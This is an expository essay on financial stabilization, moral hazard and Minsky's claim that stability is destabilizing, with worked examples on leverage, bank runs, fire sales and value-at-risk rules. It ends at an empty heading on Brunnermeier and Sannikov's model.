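# Financial stabilization, moral hazard and the claim that stability breeds instability

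## Leverage, tail risk and the claim to be tested

Financial stabilization means any policy that reduces the severity of downturns or financial distress. Central banks cut interest rates and lend in emergencies, while governments guarantee bank debts and sometimes rescue particular banks. Some economists argue that long periods of calm, and the rescues that preserve them, lead banks and investors to borrow more, so that a country eventually has rarer but larger crises instead of small ones. The American economist Hyman Minsky gave this idea its best-known form, the financial instability hypothesis, and its slogan, "stability is destabilizing". The same reasoning applies wherever somebody can choose to cushion small failures, including the early failures of artificial-intelligence systems.

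Judging the argument takes a little bank accounting.

### Leverage and forced sales

A balance sheet lists what a household or firm owns (its assets) beside the debt and equity (the owners' own money) that paid for them. *Liquidity and financial cycles* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) starts from a house worth 100 with a mortgage of 90, which leaves the household with equity of 10. Leverage is assets divided by equity, here 100/10 = 10.

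Lenders have a claim to a fixed sum, so when the assets change in value the owners take nearly all of the gain or loss. Put a bank in the household's place, with the same figures, and let it lose 5% on its assets:

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| After a 5% loss | 95 | 90 | 5 | 19 |
| After selling 45 of assets and repaying debt | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |

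If a bank has leverage of 10, a 5% loss on its assets costs the owners half their money and nearly doubles leverage, even though the bank has borrowed nothing new. A 10% loss leaves the owners with nothing at leverage of 10, but a 5% loss is enough at leverage of 20.

A bank that wants its old leverage back could also raise just 4.5 from new shareholders. But new shareholders are hard to find just after a bank has announced losses, so it is more likely to sell the 45 of assets. Suppose those sales lower the market price of everything the bank held by 2%. Its equity falls to 3.1 and its leverage after the sale is still almost 16, so it has to sell another 18. A second bank, also at leverage of 10, made no bad loans but owns the same kind of asset. It loses 2 of its 10 of equity and must also sell 18, which pushes the price down again.

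Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, define a fire sale as a forced sale at a dislocated price, in which the seller has no other way to pay its creditors and accepts whatever price it can get. The low price harms other banks, and no single seller has a reason to take that harm into account.

All this depends on banks steering towards a leverage target. Adrian and Shin tested this with quarterly US data from 1963 to 2006. Households mostly did not adjust their balance sheets, so their leverage fell when their assets gained value. Commercial banks tended to keep their leverage unchanged, as they would with a fixed target. Securities dealers, a group that included the big Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage as their assets grew. With its fixed target of 10, the table therefore understates how much dealers would sell in a downturn.

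### Runs, crises and the lender of last resort

Banks have a second weakness, which *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) describes as a mismatch: depositors can withdraw their money at any time, but the bank cannot quickly sell its loans at a good price. In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw because they expect the bank to fail. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) shows how this can bring down a healthy bank. To illustrate the model, suppose 100 people deposit 1 each and the bank promises 1.10 to anyone who withdraws early. The bank invests the money in projects that pay well if they run to the end but return only the original 1 if stopped early. If only the people who need cash withdraw early, everyone does well. If everyone withdraws early, the bank's 100 pays about 91 of them and the rest get nothing. Depositors who expect a run are therefore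 right to join it, so the expectation of a run can cause one.

Real banks may not fail this way. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, distinguish insolvent banks from solvent banks that a run can cause to fail. A bank has deposits D, cash C and loans L, and borrowers will eventually repay a fraction θ of the loans' value. The bank is insolvent if θ is below (D − C)/L, because it then cannot repay its depositors even if none of them runs. Closing a bank early destroys a further fraction ρ of what its loans are worth, so a run can cause a solvent bank to fail if θ is below (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L). With deposits of 90, cash of 10, loans of 90 and a ρ of one tenth, the bank fails even without a run if repayment is below about 89%, and depositors have no reason to run if it is above about 99%. Between these levels, a run causes the failure of a bank that would otherwise have survived.

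Historical evidence suggests that most failed banks were below the lower line. *What Do Over 3,000 Bank Runs Teach Us About Banking Crises?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by the same three economists, uses newspaper reports of American runs between 1863 and 1934. Of the banks that suffered a run, 38% failed. The failure rate was 63% among the weakest tenth and essentially zero among the strongest tenth. Their review adds that creditors of failed banks recovered 75% of their claims on average, which points to insolvency unless closure itself destroyed a great deal of value. A policy that only stops runs may therefore prevent less loss than Diamond and Dybvig's model implies. The economists acknowledge, however, that runs may matter much more in the very worst crises and can do harm without closing a bank.

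Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, define a banking crisis as significant distress in a country's banking system, rather than at one bank, together with significant intervention by the authorities. The intervention must normally include at least three of six measures, such as nationalizations, broad guarantees or heavy emergency lending. When losses are severe enough, they drop the intervention requirement. They count 164 crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

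That definition makes it hard to test whether rescues cause crises, because the rescue is part of what puts an event on the list. A rescue can also keep an event off the list. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits. The Federal Reserve opened a new lending facility, the authorities protected the bank's uninsured depositors, and the run did not spread. Emergency lending peaked at about 1% of US banks' liabilities, below the 5% threshold, and Laeven and Valencia record no systemic crisis.

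The lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to solvent institutions when nobody else will. Humphrey, in *Lender of Last Resort*, traces the doctrine to the banker Henry Thornton in 1802 and the journalist Walter Bagehot in 1873. Their rules were to lend freely in a panic, at a penalty rate and on good collateral, and to let insolvent banks fail. A bailout breaks the last of these rules, since it uses public money or guarantees to spare a particular institution's creditors or owners a loss. Thornton warned that if the Bank of England relieved every country bank that had been rash, it "might encourage their improvidence". Economists now call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The line between lending and bailing out is clear in principle but harder to draw during a panic, when nobody is sure what a bank's loans are worth.

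### Volatility and tail risk

Volatility is how much prices or output ordinarily move. Statisticians usually measure it as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, over a recent period. Tail risk is the chance and size of rare, very large losses. The two can come apart completely, as in these invented annual results, in per cent of assets, for two funds:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
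|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Fund B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −30 |

Over the first nine years, both funds have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but Fund B earns one point more every year, so an investor looking back from year 9 would prefer it. Suppose Fund B earns the extra point as a premium for selling earthquake insurance, and an earthquake comes in year 10. An owner with leverage of 10 still has more than half of the equity after Fund A's bad year. The same owner in Fund B loses everything, and the lenders also take a large loss.

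A longer record would help only if it were very long. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) puts the frequency of banking crises in a typical rich country at one every 37 years. If crises struck at random at that rate, about three in four ten-year periods would contain none. Volatility also rises too late to give much warning. The companion note *Low risk as a predictor of financial crises* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) describes a sequence in which quiet markets breed optimism, banks lend more and to worse borrowers, loans go bad, and only then does volatility jump. A bank that sets its borrowing by recent volatility therefore tends to be most exposed just before the jump.

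### The weak, middle and strong claims

"Stability breeds instability" can mean at least three things.

- Weak claim: calm, or the expectation of rescue, makes people take more risk.
- Middle claim: that extra risk-taking makes later crises likelier or larger.
- Strong claim: the added later losses exceed the losses that stabilization prevented.

The weak claim can hold while the middle one fails. After a quiet decade, savers might move their money from government bonds into shares without borrowing. They have taken more risk, and they are poorer when the market drops. But no lender can force them to sell and no depositor runs, so the drop need not cause a crisis.

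The difference between the middle and strong claims can be seen in a country that would have ten small crises in a century, each costing 3% of a year's output, or 30% in total. Its central bank learns to stop them, but banks respond by raising their leverage, and once in the century a crisis arrives that the central bank cannot stop. If that crisis costs 20%, the middle claim is true because the crisis is more than six times as large as any of the old ones, but the strong claim is false because the country has still saved 10% of a year's output. If it costs 45%, both claims are true. The banks' leverage might be the same in either case. Distinguishing the two cases requires an estimate of the 30% that the prevented crises would have cost, which nobody can observe directly.

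Most of the available evidence does not test the third claim. Danielsson and colleagues assembled data on stock-market volatility and banking crises for 60 countries over as much as 211 years. They found that after long quiet periods credit and leverage grow, which supports the weak claim, and banking crises become more likely, which supports the middle one. They did not try to measure the benefits of the quiet years. A study by Calomiris and Jaremski of American states that insured deposits before the federal scheme existed has the same limit. As Correia and colleagues report it, insured banks lent more during the farm boom of the First World War and ran down their cash and capital, then took steep losses when crop prices fell. That is good evidence for the first two claims, but on the third, Correia and colleagues say only that the benefits of stopping runs have to be weighed against such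 costs.

### Four routes from calm to risk

Calm could raise later risk in four ways. The first is optimism: people who have seen few losses for years come to think losses unlikely, and they borrow and lend more. The second is risk limits that loosen when markets are quiet, which can increase risk-taking even if nobody's opinions change. Many banks cap their value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that they will exceed only on rare days, and calculate it partly from recent volatility. When volatility falls, the same cap permits a bigger position. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2013) finds that banks' leverage moves in the opposite direction to their value-at-risk.

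Thornton worried about expected rescue. Banks take risks, and their creditors stop asking about them, because they expect someone else to pay. Lost information is the least familiar of the four routes. Before deposit insurance, a severe run often ended in a suspension of withdrawals, during which examiners or the local association of banks inspected the books, reopened the solvent banks and closed the others. Runs were a crude way to prompt inspections, but if support arrives first and no one inspects the banks afterwards, bad loans can stay hidden and keep growing. Supervisors can prevent this by examining banks anyway, so the effect of this route depends heavily on what follows the rescue.

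The routes are hard to separate in data because successful rescues also produce calm, so a rise in borrowing after ten quiet years could come from any of them. The difference matters for policy. Optimistic beliefs and loosening risk limits could both operate in a country whose government had never saved a bank. Making creditors bear losses, or charging banks for the guarantees they receive, reduces the incentive to borrow that comes from expecting a rescue, but would do little about a risk limit calculated from the last quiet year. For that, a regulator would have to cap leverage directly or require banks to use loss records long enough to include a crisis.

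## Minsky's financial instability hypothesis

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) was thirteen when the American banking system collapsed in the winter of 1932–33, and he spent much of his career asking whether such a collapse could happen again. He taught economics at Washington University in St. Louis and thought the standard theory could not answer this question because it left out banks and debts. His own answer, the financial instability hypothesis, is that an economy can become fragile without an outside shock, because good years change the kinds of debt firms and banks are willing to carry. He relied mostly on optimism, one of the four routes from calm to risk. Rescue became important in his work after 1966, when the Federal Reserve had to calm a financial panic for the first time since the war.

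### Profits and the payment of old debts

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) starts with a firm that borrows money to buy a machine and promises to make payments later. Those payments have to come out of profits that nobody can yet know, so every firm with debts has a schedule of payments it has promised and a schedule of receipts it hopes for. When a businessman and a banker negotiate a loan, they are arguing about the expected receipts, with the businessman optimistic and the banker sceptical.

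Whether the receipts arrive depends on what other firms do. Minsky took this point from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Suppose that workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits. Firms that make consumer goods pay wages of 60. Firms that make machines pay wages of 20 and sell the machines for 30. Workers spend their 80 on consumer goods, which leaves the firms that make those goods with a profit of 20, and the machine makers have a profit of 10. Total profits are 30, exactly what firms spent on machines. If the government now hands out 10 more than it collects in taxes, and the people who receive it spend it, profits rise to 40. In this simple model:

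profits = investment + government deficit

In *Can “It” Happen Again?*, a collection of his essays from 1957 to 1980, Minsky (1982) adds the trade surplus and owners' own consumption to the right-hand side of the equation and subtracts workers' saving. The equation is an accounting identity, so it must hold under its assumptions. Minsky's economic claim is that causation runs from firms' investment decisions to profits.

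It follows that firms can pay for last year's machines only if firms in general keep buying machines this year. If the firms in the example owe 25, they can pay when investment is 30. If investment drops to 15, profits also drop to 15 and the firms fall 10 short, even if every machine works as promised. Minsky called earning enough to meet a debt "validating" it, so in his terms current investment validates past debts. A government deficit can also sustain profits. If the deficit rises by 15 while investment falls by 15, profits stay at 30 and the firms can pay.

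### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by comparing the two timetables. Hedge borrowers expect enough income to pay both the interest and the principal as they fall due. (The name has nothing to do with hedge funds.) Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but not all of the principal, so they need new loans to repay old ones. Ponzi borrowers cannot even pay the interest and have to borrow more or sell something to meet it. The same borrower, with an income of 100 and a debt of 1,000, can fall into any of the three groups:

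| Interest rate | Interest due | Principal due | Income | Must borrow or sell | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 100 | nothing | Hedge |
| 5% | 50 | 200 | 100 | 150 | Speculative |
| 12% | 120 | 200 | 100 | 220 | Ponzi |

The first two rows have the same debt, income and interest rate, and differ only in how soon the principal falls due. Measures such as debt divided by income are therefore the same for both. The position of the borrower in the last row gets worse by itself. If lenders renew all the principal and also lend the missing interest each year, the debt is 1,020 after one year and about 1,350 after ten.

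Minsky named Ponzi finance after Charles Ponzi, who paid old depositors in Boston with the money of new ones, but did not think it was usually fraud. The builder of a power station, for example, earns nothing for years and may have to borrow to pay interest until the station opens. In the early 1970s American households bought shares in trusts that financed property construction, and many of these trusts turned out to depend on selling the buildings quickly at a good price.

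Hedge borrowers need customers to keep buying. Speculative borrowers also need lenders to renew their loans every year at an interest rate they can afford. In the example, if the whole 1,000 falls due each year, the borrower becomes a Ponzi borrower once the rate passes 10%.

A rise in rates also reduces the value of what the borrower owns. An investor who wants a 5% return would pay 2,000 for a perpetual income of 100 a year, so an owner with debt of 1,000 has equity of 1,000 and leverage of 2. An investor who wants 12% would pay only 833, which is less than the debt. Minsky attributed the troubles of the property trusts, the airlines and New York City in 1974–75 to such reversals, though in each case income had also fallen short of what the borrowers expected.

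Banks are speculative borrowers because they fund slow-paying loans with deposits and could never repay everybody out of income. Yet in the 1992 paper Minsky writes that banks, along with governments and companies that live on short-term paper, "are typically hedge units". This contradicts his own definition, and the sentence comes directly after his description of borrowers who need to renew their debts. "Hedge" is almost certainly a slip for "speculative", since Minsky wrote in 1977 that a bank with short-term deposits normally engages in speculative finance, and repeated the claim in 1978 without the qualification. Taken literally, the 1992 sentence would make banks the safest borrowers in the system, when in Minsky's scheme they depend on renewing their debts more than almost anyone.

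### How good years change the mix of borrowers

Minsky put the hypothesis into two theorems. The first is that an economy is stable under some ways of financing and unstable under others: it tends to correct disturbances when hedge finance dominates, and to amplify them when speculative and Ponzi finance have a large weight. The second is that over long periods of prosperity an economy moves from the stable kind of financing to the unstable kind. He called these theorems but gave no proofs in the 1992 paper, so they are better read as claims about how economies behave. (A different pair of "theorems", on the limits of free markets and of policy, appears in an unpublished paper of 1985.)

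The theorem about prosperity is a version of the weak claim, and the two theorems together give the middle claim. Neither bears on the strong claim.

Minsky described the change in the mix of borrowers as a series of steps. Just after a crisis, bankers lend only to firms that could pay in a bad year, so borrowers' expected income exceeds their promised payments by a comfortable margin of safety. Over several good years, firms pay without difficulty and those that borrowed most do best. In Minsky's words, "it paid to lever". Bankers and firms conclude that the old margins were wider than they needed to be.

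The lower cost of short-term loans then draws hedge borrowers into speculative finance. Mehrling (2015), in *Minsky’s Financial Instability Hypothesis and Modern Economics*, explains that savers accept a lower return on money they can get back soon, so a firm can cut its costs by paying for a factory with a short loan and renewing it. This makes the firm a speculative borrower even though its business hasn't changed. Banks also find new ways to raise money. Minsky spent time at a Wall Street brokerage in the 1950s, where he learned how banks lent each other spare reserves and borrowed against securities. These practices let banks keep lending when the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain them.

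The extra lending raises the price of existing buildings and machines, which makes producing new ones more profitable. Investment rises, and by the profit equation profits rise with it, so the bolder lenders appear to have been right.

The boom ends when short-term interest rates jump. Firms with half-built factories need money to finish them whatever the interest rate, and more and more borrowers need new loans to repay old ones. Sooner or later the central bank tries to restrain inflation, or banks cannot expand their lending fast enough, and rates rise sharply. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers have to sell assets. Asset prices fall, firms stop investing, and the fall in investment reduces profits. By then even some firms that began as hedge borrowers cannot pay their debts.

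Several economists, including Ben Bernanke in 1983, objected that Minsky's hypothesis requires people to be irrational. Tymoigne (2006), in *The Minskyan System, Part I*, replies that it only requires them to rely on experience when they cannot know the future. Euphoria may develop, but only late, and Minsky thought it did not last long. Competition also discourages caution. Tymoigne quotes the economist Albert Wojnilower, whose bank clients asked him in the 1960s how far they could safely depart from old standards. He told them to stay with the majority, because regulators might punish a bank that moved ahead of the others and a bank that lagged behind would lose business, but the authorities could not punish all the banks in the middle without hurting the whole economy. Tymoigne's reply is convincing about the 1960s, but Wojnilower's advice relied partly on the authorities not letting everyone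 fail, so it is evidence that banks took risks because they expected to be rescued as well as because they were optimistic.

Minsky had most of this argument long before the slogan "stability is destabilizing". In 1957 he wrote that the new practices of a long prosperity would in time make the money market so unstable that a slight reversal could set off a crisis. The wording closest to the slogan in the collected essays comes from 1978, when he wrote that stability, "or tranquility", is destabilizing in a world with capitalist finance and "a cyclical past". The slogan omits this qualification, which matters because people can relax their standards only if bad times once made those standards strict. *Minsky Crisis* (2011), a working paper from the Levy Economics Institute, where Minsky spent his last years, uses the slogan to summarize his whole account of the postwar economy.

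### Rescue without approval

Minsky still thought governments should intervene in crises. He thought the United States had avoided a second Great Depression for two reasons. The central bank lent in emergencies, and the government was large enough for its deficit to rise steeply in a recession, which, by the profit equation, kept firms' profits up. He estimated that in 1980 each extra percentage point of unemployment added $27–30 billion to the federal deficit without any new decision by Congress.

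Minsky had three main cases in mind. In 1966 investors pulled out of the tradable certificates that banks sold to raise money. The Federal Reserve stepped in to calm the market, although this worked against its own effort to hold down inflation by slowing bank lending. *From the “Credit Crunch” of ‘66, to the March Massacre* describes this as the first time since the Depression and the war that the Federal Reserve had to act as lender of last resort in a case that was neither a fraud nor an isolated event. In 1970 the Penn Central railroad failed and investors pulled out of commercial paper, the short-term IOUs of large companies. In 1974 the Franklin National Bank of New York, which had held assets of $5 billion, failed after a run on its overseas branch. Each time the Federal Reserve supported the market, a government deficit supported profits, and the economy recovered with higher inflation.

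In Minsky's view, each of these rescues also validated the practices that had made it necessary. Certificates and commercial paper had spread during the boom as ways to borrow more at short notice. Because the Federal Reserve kept the markets for them open, investors learned that they could use these instruments again. The money it put into the banks also allowed them to start the next expansion of credit. Mehrling (2023), in *Minsky and Kindleberger*, argues that because government spending keeps firms from having to clear their debts, each cycle starts from a more fragile position than the last. *Minsky Crisis* goes further and argues that cushioning crashes rewards the people who caused them, so crises become more frequent and severe until a great depression is possible again.

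This is moral hazard, and the evidence for it in Minsky's essays is thin. He shows that inflation peaked higher in each cycle from 1966 to 1979 and that the lowest unemployment rate of each cycle also rose. That fits the middle claim. But there were only three cycles, and the essays do not separate the effect of the rescues from that of Vietnam war spending, which he notes raised the deficit in the late 1960s, or of the jump in oil prices in 1973–74.

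On the strong claim he took the opposite side. He set out a government's choices in a crisis as combinations of two decisions, whether the central bank lends and whether the government runs a large deficit:

| | Central bank lends freely | Central bank stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| Large deficit | 1974–75: quick recovery, then higher inflation | An option for the 1980s: bankruptcies, a long, deep recession, then more careful finance |
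| Attempt to balance the budget | An option in 1930–31: a worse recession than with a deficit, but no disaster | 1929–32: the Great Depression |

Minsky accepted part of the case for letting a crisis run (the top right-hand box). He agreed that bankruptcies would make firms and banks conservative, and that quiet growth should eventually follow. But he thought that the recovery could take a very long time, that deficits would have to support incomes throughout, and that the new calm would lead firms and banks to experiment with debt again. He hoped that the Federal Reserve would "never again stand aside" while financial institutions became insolvent. He believed that "stability is destabilizing" but rejected its use as an argument against rescue.

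Minsky wanted to keep the rescues but restrict the borrowing. In 1977 he called for a "good financial society" that would limit speculative finance by firms and banks. He also suggested that government finance the most expensive long-lived investments, so that private firms would not have to fund them with short-term debt. Mehrling adds that Minsky wanted the Federal Reserve to lend to a wider range of institutions in normal times and to favour sound financing in the collateral it accepted, which would give it influence over banks before a crisis. In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986), Minsky argued for closer Federal Reserve supervision of banks.

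Minsky saw a difficulty in this programme but did not solve it. If bankers come to think during good years that old standards are too strict, regulators can too. By his account, the rules on what banks could do loosened gradually during the calm after 1945. He also quoted a 1936 warning by his teacher Henry Simons that prohibited banking practices tend to return in new forms. Minsky concluded that each generation would have to redesign its rules. He said he was more confident in diagnosing problems than in prescribing remedies.

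### The quiet decades of American banking

Minsky thought that calm breeds crises, so he had to explain why the United States had no serious financial crisis from the end of the Second World War until 1966. He argued that the economy came out of the war with unusually safe balance sheets. Households, firms and banks held large amounts of government debt, which does not lose its face value in a slump, and they remembered the Depression well enough to want to keep it. They added private debt slowly, and their debt ratios returned to pre-Depression levels only after years without trouble.

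In a 1963 essay, Minsky divided national output by the stock of government debt and other assets whose value would not fall in a slump, so a high ratio means a thin cushion against losses. The ratio rose from 2.8 in 1922 to 5.0 in 1929, fell to 0.8 by 1945, and had risen only to 2.1 by 1962. He thought this helped to explain why a sharp fall in share prices set off a collapse in 1929 but not in 1962. Company debts were also lower relative to income in 1962 than in 1929. Household debts were higher, but he pointed out that mortgages had changed. The timing of payments matters because a family that repays its mortgage from wages over twenty-five years is a hedge borrower, while a family that owes the whole sum after five years is a speculative one, even if both owe the same amount.

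The figures are good evidence for the weak claim, that private borrowers added risk during a long calm, but they are less useful for predicting when trouble will come. If the ratio had kept rising at its average pace since 1945, it would have been about 2.6 in 1966, a little below its 1922 level. So by this measure, the economy was about as well cushioned at the first credit crunch as at the start of the 1920s boom. The crisis was mild, which helps Minsky's case somewhat.

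Other explanations fit the same twenty years. The reforms of the 1930s introduced deposit insurance and new limits on what banks could do, and these may have kept banks safe regardless of what people remembered. Minsky credited them too, along with the larger government budget, but his evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. Chance could also explain a good deal. If banking crises struck at random at the rate that Danielsson and colleagues estimate for rich countries, about 58% of twenty-year periods would contain none.

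Minsky deserves credit for a forecast. In 1960, while financial markets were still calm, he wrote that changes in banks' assets since the war had made a financial crisis more likely, and that this trend would continue if the private boom did. Six years later the Federal Reserve was lending to stop a panic. However, Minsky gave no date, which made his forecast hard to prove wrong.

### What could refute the hypothesis

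A long expansion in which the share of speculative and Ponzi borrowers did not rise would refute Minsky's claim about prosperity. It is hard to tell whether this has ever happened, because ordinary statistics record how much borrowers owe but seldom when payments are due. Minsky accepted that only a thorough analysis of cash flows across the economy could show how much of its finance was speculative, but he never carried one out for the whole economy. His best-known early essay, written in 1966 and revised in 1970, presents no empirical research. He suggested that simulations might be the best test because crises are so rare and short.

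His claim that fragile finance leads to crises is even harder to test. The 1963 essay has two boundaries for debt relative to income. Below the lower one, a given fall in income cannot start a debt deflation, the spiral in which falling prices and incomes make debts harder to pay and force more sales. Above the upper one, the same fall must start one. Between them it may, with a probability that rises with debt. He gave no figure for either boundary, so if an economy might lie between them, either outcome fits the theory. He also held that institutions and policy usually stop an emerging crisis. He could therefore count a crisis as confirmation and, if none came, say that institutions and policy had prevented it. In 1967 the economist David Meiselman rightly complained that the theory was full of "empty boxes".

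Parts of Minsky's hypothesis can still be tested. Danielsson and colleagues, for example, tested a prediction about long quiet periods, and it could have proved false. Minsky also held that the same rise in interest rates does more harm when more borrowers depend on renewing their loans. Data on when debts fall due could show that this is wrong.

Another objection comes from the profit equation. Tymoigne reports that Marc Lavoie and other critics accused Minsky of a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each firm is true of all firms together. One firm that borrows to invest becomes more indebted, but if all firms invest more, their total profits rise by the same amount, so their debt as a group may not rise relative to their income. In the simplest version of the model, total profits are enough to pay for all investment without borrowing. Minsky noticed this,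 and wrote that rising profits frustrate the attempts of firms and bankers to finance investment with debt.

Minsky has a partial answer. Firms may use profits to pay dividends, or borrow to buy existing buildings and one another's shares, and those loans add to debt without adding to investment. Firms can also replace long loans with short ones, which makes them more fragile even if their total debt stays the same. Debts did rise relative to income between 1948 and 1962, for both households and companies. But the drift towards fragile finance does not follow from the profit equation, and a boom financed mostly out of profits could avoid it, so each boom's data must be checked for it.

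### Formal versions

Minsky wrote his mature theory almost entirely in words, so economists who turned it into mathematics had to choose which parts to keep. Many modeled shocks to an economy in balance, and there is now a very large literature of such models. The historian Charles Kindleberger made it easier to read Minsky this way. His book *Manias, Panics, and Crashes* (1978) made the "Minsky model" famous, and in it a boom begins with an outside event such as a war. Mehrling's comparison of the two men shows that for Minsky, the outside event was the pinprick that bursts an already fragile system.

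A model that starts with a shock can include the second half of Minsky's story, in which debts force sales and the sales lower prices and profits. It leaves out the first half, in which calm produces the debt, unless it also explains why borrowers were so exposed when the shock hit. Such a model can show how much damage a given amount of debt will do, but it can't be evidence that calm produced the debt.

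The other option is to model how people learn from calm. A lender who has seen 2 bad years in 20 might put the chance of a bad year at 10%. A risky loan that earns 1 in a good year and loses 15 in a bad one then has an average loss of 0.6, so the lender refuses it. After twenty more good years, the record is 2 bad years in 40, the lender puts the chance at 5%, and the same loan has an average gain of 0.2. The lender has reasoned sensibly throughout and now makes the loan. This keeps the weak claim without assuming euphoria, but it depends on a short memory. After the same twenty good years, a lender with 200 years of records, 20 of them bad, would lower the chance only from 10% to about 9% and would still refuse.

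Even this model leaves out what Minsky thought most important. In the model, the loan's true odds stay the same and only the lender's estimate of them changes. In Minsky's economy, the odds get worse while the estimate improves, because other lenders are learning the same lesson and their borrowers will need to sell at the same moment. The lending also helps create the good years, since it pays for the investment that produces the profits. Tymoigne lists twelve elements that a faithful model would need, including financial innovation and changing conventions about safe debt, and warns that leaving out even one may lose the dynamics. But a model with all twelve would have so many adjustable parts that it could be made to fit almost any history.

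## How low volatility raises leverage

In Minsky's account, bankers relax their standards because good years change their expectations. Risk limits that loosen in quiet markets can raise borrowing even if nobody's expectations change. The most widely used of these limits is based on value-at-risk.

### Value-at-risk and the leverage it permits

Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed with a small, stated probability. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at 99% confidence expects to lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not measure how much it would lose on such a day.

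Suppose a bank keeps its equity equal to its value-at-risk. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, write this as two lines:

equity = value-at-risk per dollar of assets × assets

leverage = assets / equity = 1 / value-at-risk per dollar of assets

They set value-at-risk at a fixed multiple of the standard deviation of returns, so if volatility halves, permitted leverage doubles. Take a bank with equity of 10, first in a rough market and then in a quiet one:

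| | Rough market | Quiet market |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk per dollar of assets | 10% | 5% |
| Assets the rule permits | 100 | 200 |
| Leverage | 10 | 20 |
| Loss if prices fall 6% | 6 | 12 |
| Equity left | 4 | none, and lenders lose 2 |

A 6% fall in prices costs the bank 60% of its equity in the rough market and all of it in the quiet one. Yet the bank estimates that it is no more likely to fail in the quiet market, because it thinks a 6% fall has become much rarer and has borrowed just enough to bring its estimated chance of failure back to where it was. Borrowing set by recent volatility becomes dangerous when the quiet period ends.

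Adrian and Shin offer a reason why banks would follow such a rule. In their model, the owners of a heavily indebted bank are tempted to make riskier loans because they keep the gains while their creditors bear part of the losses. Creditors respond by limiting the bank's leverage. Under fairly general conditions, this limit keeps the bank's probability of failure the same in volatile and calm markets. This moral hazard is between a bank and its lenders, so it doesn't depend on the prospect of a government bailout.

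There is good evidence that large banks behave roughly like this. Adrian and Shin studied the disclosures of eight of the largest American banks and securities dealers. Value-at-risk per dollar of assets was steady from 2001 to early 2007, then rose more than five standard deviations above its earlier average during the crisis. Value-at-risk per dollar of equity moved much less, because the firms cut their leverage. Adrian and Shin conclude that the firms behaved as if they were holding value-at-risk constant relative to equity, even at the height of the crisis. They also found that, for American securities dealers as a group from 1990 to 2012, each additional dollar of assets came with almost exactly a dollar of additional debt and hardly any change in equity.

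Adrian and Shin measure equity as the firms' accounts record it. If equity is measured by the stock-market value of the firms' shares instead, the pattern reverses, and leverage rises in a crisis because share prices collapse. They use the accounting measure because they want to know how much banks lend, and it seems the right one for that question. A claim that bank leverage "rose" in 2008 may therefore depend on which measure the writer used.

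### When limits tighten together

The table treats the 6% fall as an outside shock, but banks' forced sales also push prices down, which forces more sales. A value-at-risk rule makes this loop worse than a fixed leverage target does, because it lowers the bank's target leverage when volatility rises.

If prices fall by 2%, the quiet-market bank's assets drop from 200 to 196 and its equity from 10 to 6. If value-at-risk stays at 5%, the bank can then hold only 120 in assets, so it must sell 76. But the fall will probably also raise measured volatility. If value-at-risk rises to 8%, the bank can hold only 75 and must sell 121, more than half of its assets. The rough-market bank, with assets of 100, would have to sell only 18 after the same fall, provided its value-at-risk didn't rise.

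The loop also works when prices rise. If they rise by 1%, the quiet-market bank has equity of 12 and can hold assets of 240, so it buys another 38. These purchases push prices up a little further, and if the steady rise makes markets look calmer, the limit loosens again.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand model this with two groups of investors. Households and pension funds buy on value, and banks buy as much as their value-at-risk rule allows. The banks don't mind risk, but when they lose equity the rule constrains them more tightly, and they behave as though they had become more averse to risk. Volatility increases at the same time, so investors demand a higher return on every risky asset, and borrowers whom the banks used to fund can no longer get loans. Unrelated assets start to fall together because the same banks are selling them all, so spreading money across such assets protects a bank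 least during a crisis.

A value-at-risk rule doesn't always amplify shocks. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, builds a model in which the effect depends on how a shock changes expected defaults, the demand for credit and the bank's own balance sheet. If lenders come to expect more defaults, the bank cuts its leverage, and credit falls by more than the bank's losses alone would explain. Under other conditions leverage moves against the business cycle, and the rule dampens the shock's effect on lending. Whether the rule amplifies a downturn is partly an empirical question, and the data from the eight American firms show amplification in only one crisis.

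The American economist John Geanakoplos describes a closely related mechanism that he calls the leverage cycle. In his account, lenders limit leverage by demanding a margin, the part of the purchase price that a buyer must pay from his own money. A 5% margin permits leverage of 20, and a 10% margin permits leverage of 10. In quiet times lenders feel safe and ask for small margins, so the people who are most optimistic about an asset can buy a lot of it and set its price. When bad news also makes the future harder to predict, those buyers lose most of their wealth just as lenders raise margins, and the asset passes to people who never thought it was worth much. Geanakoplos's cycle depends on buyers disagreeing about what an asset is worth, whereas the value-at-risk loop would work even if everyone agreed.

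### Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model

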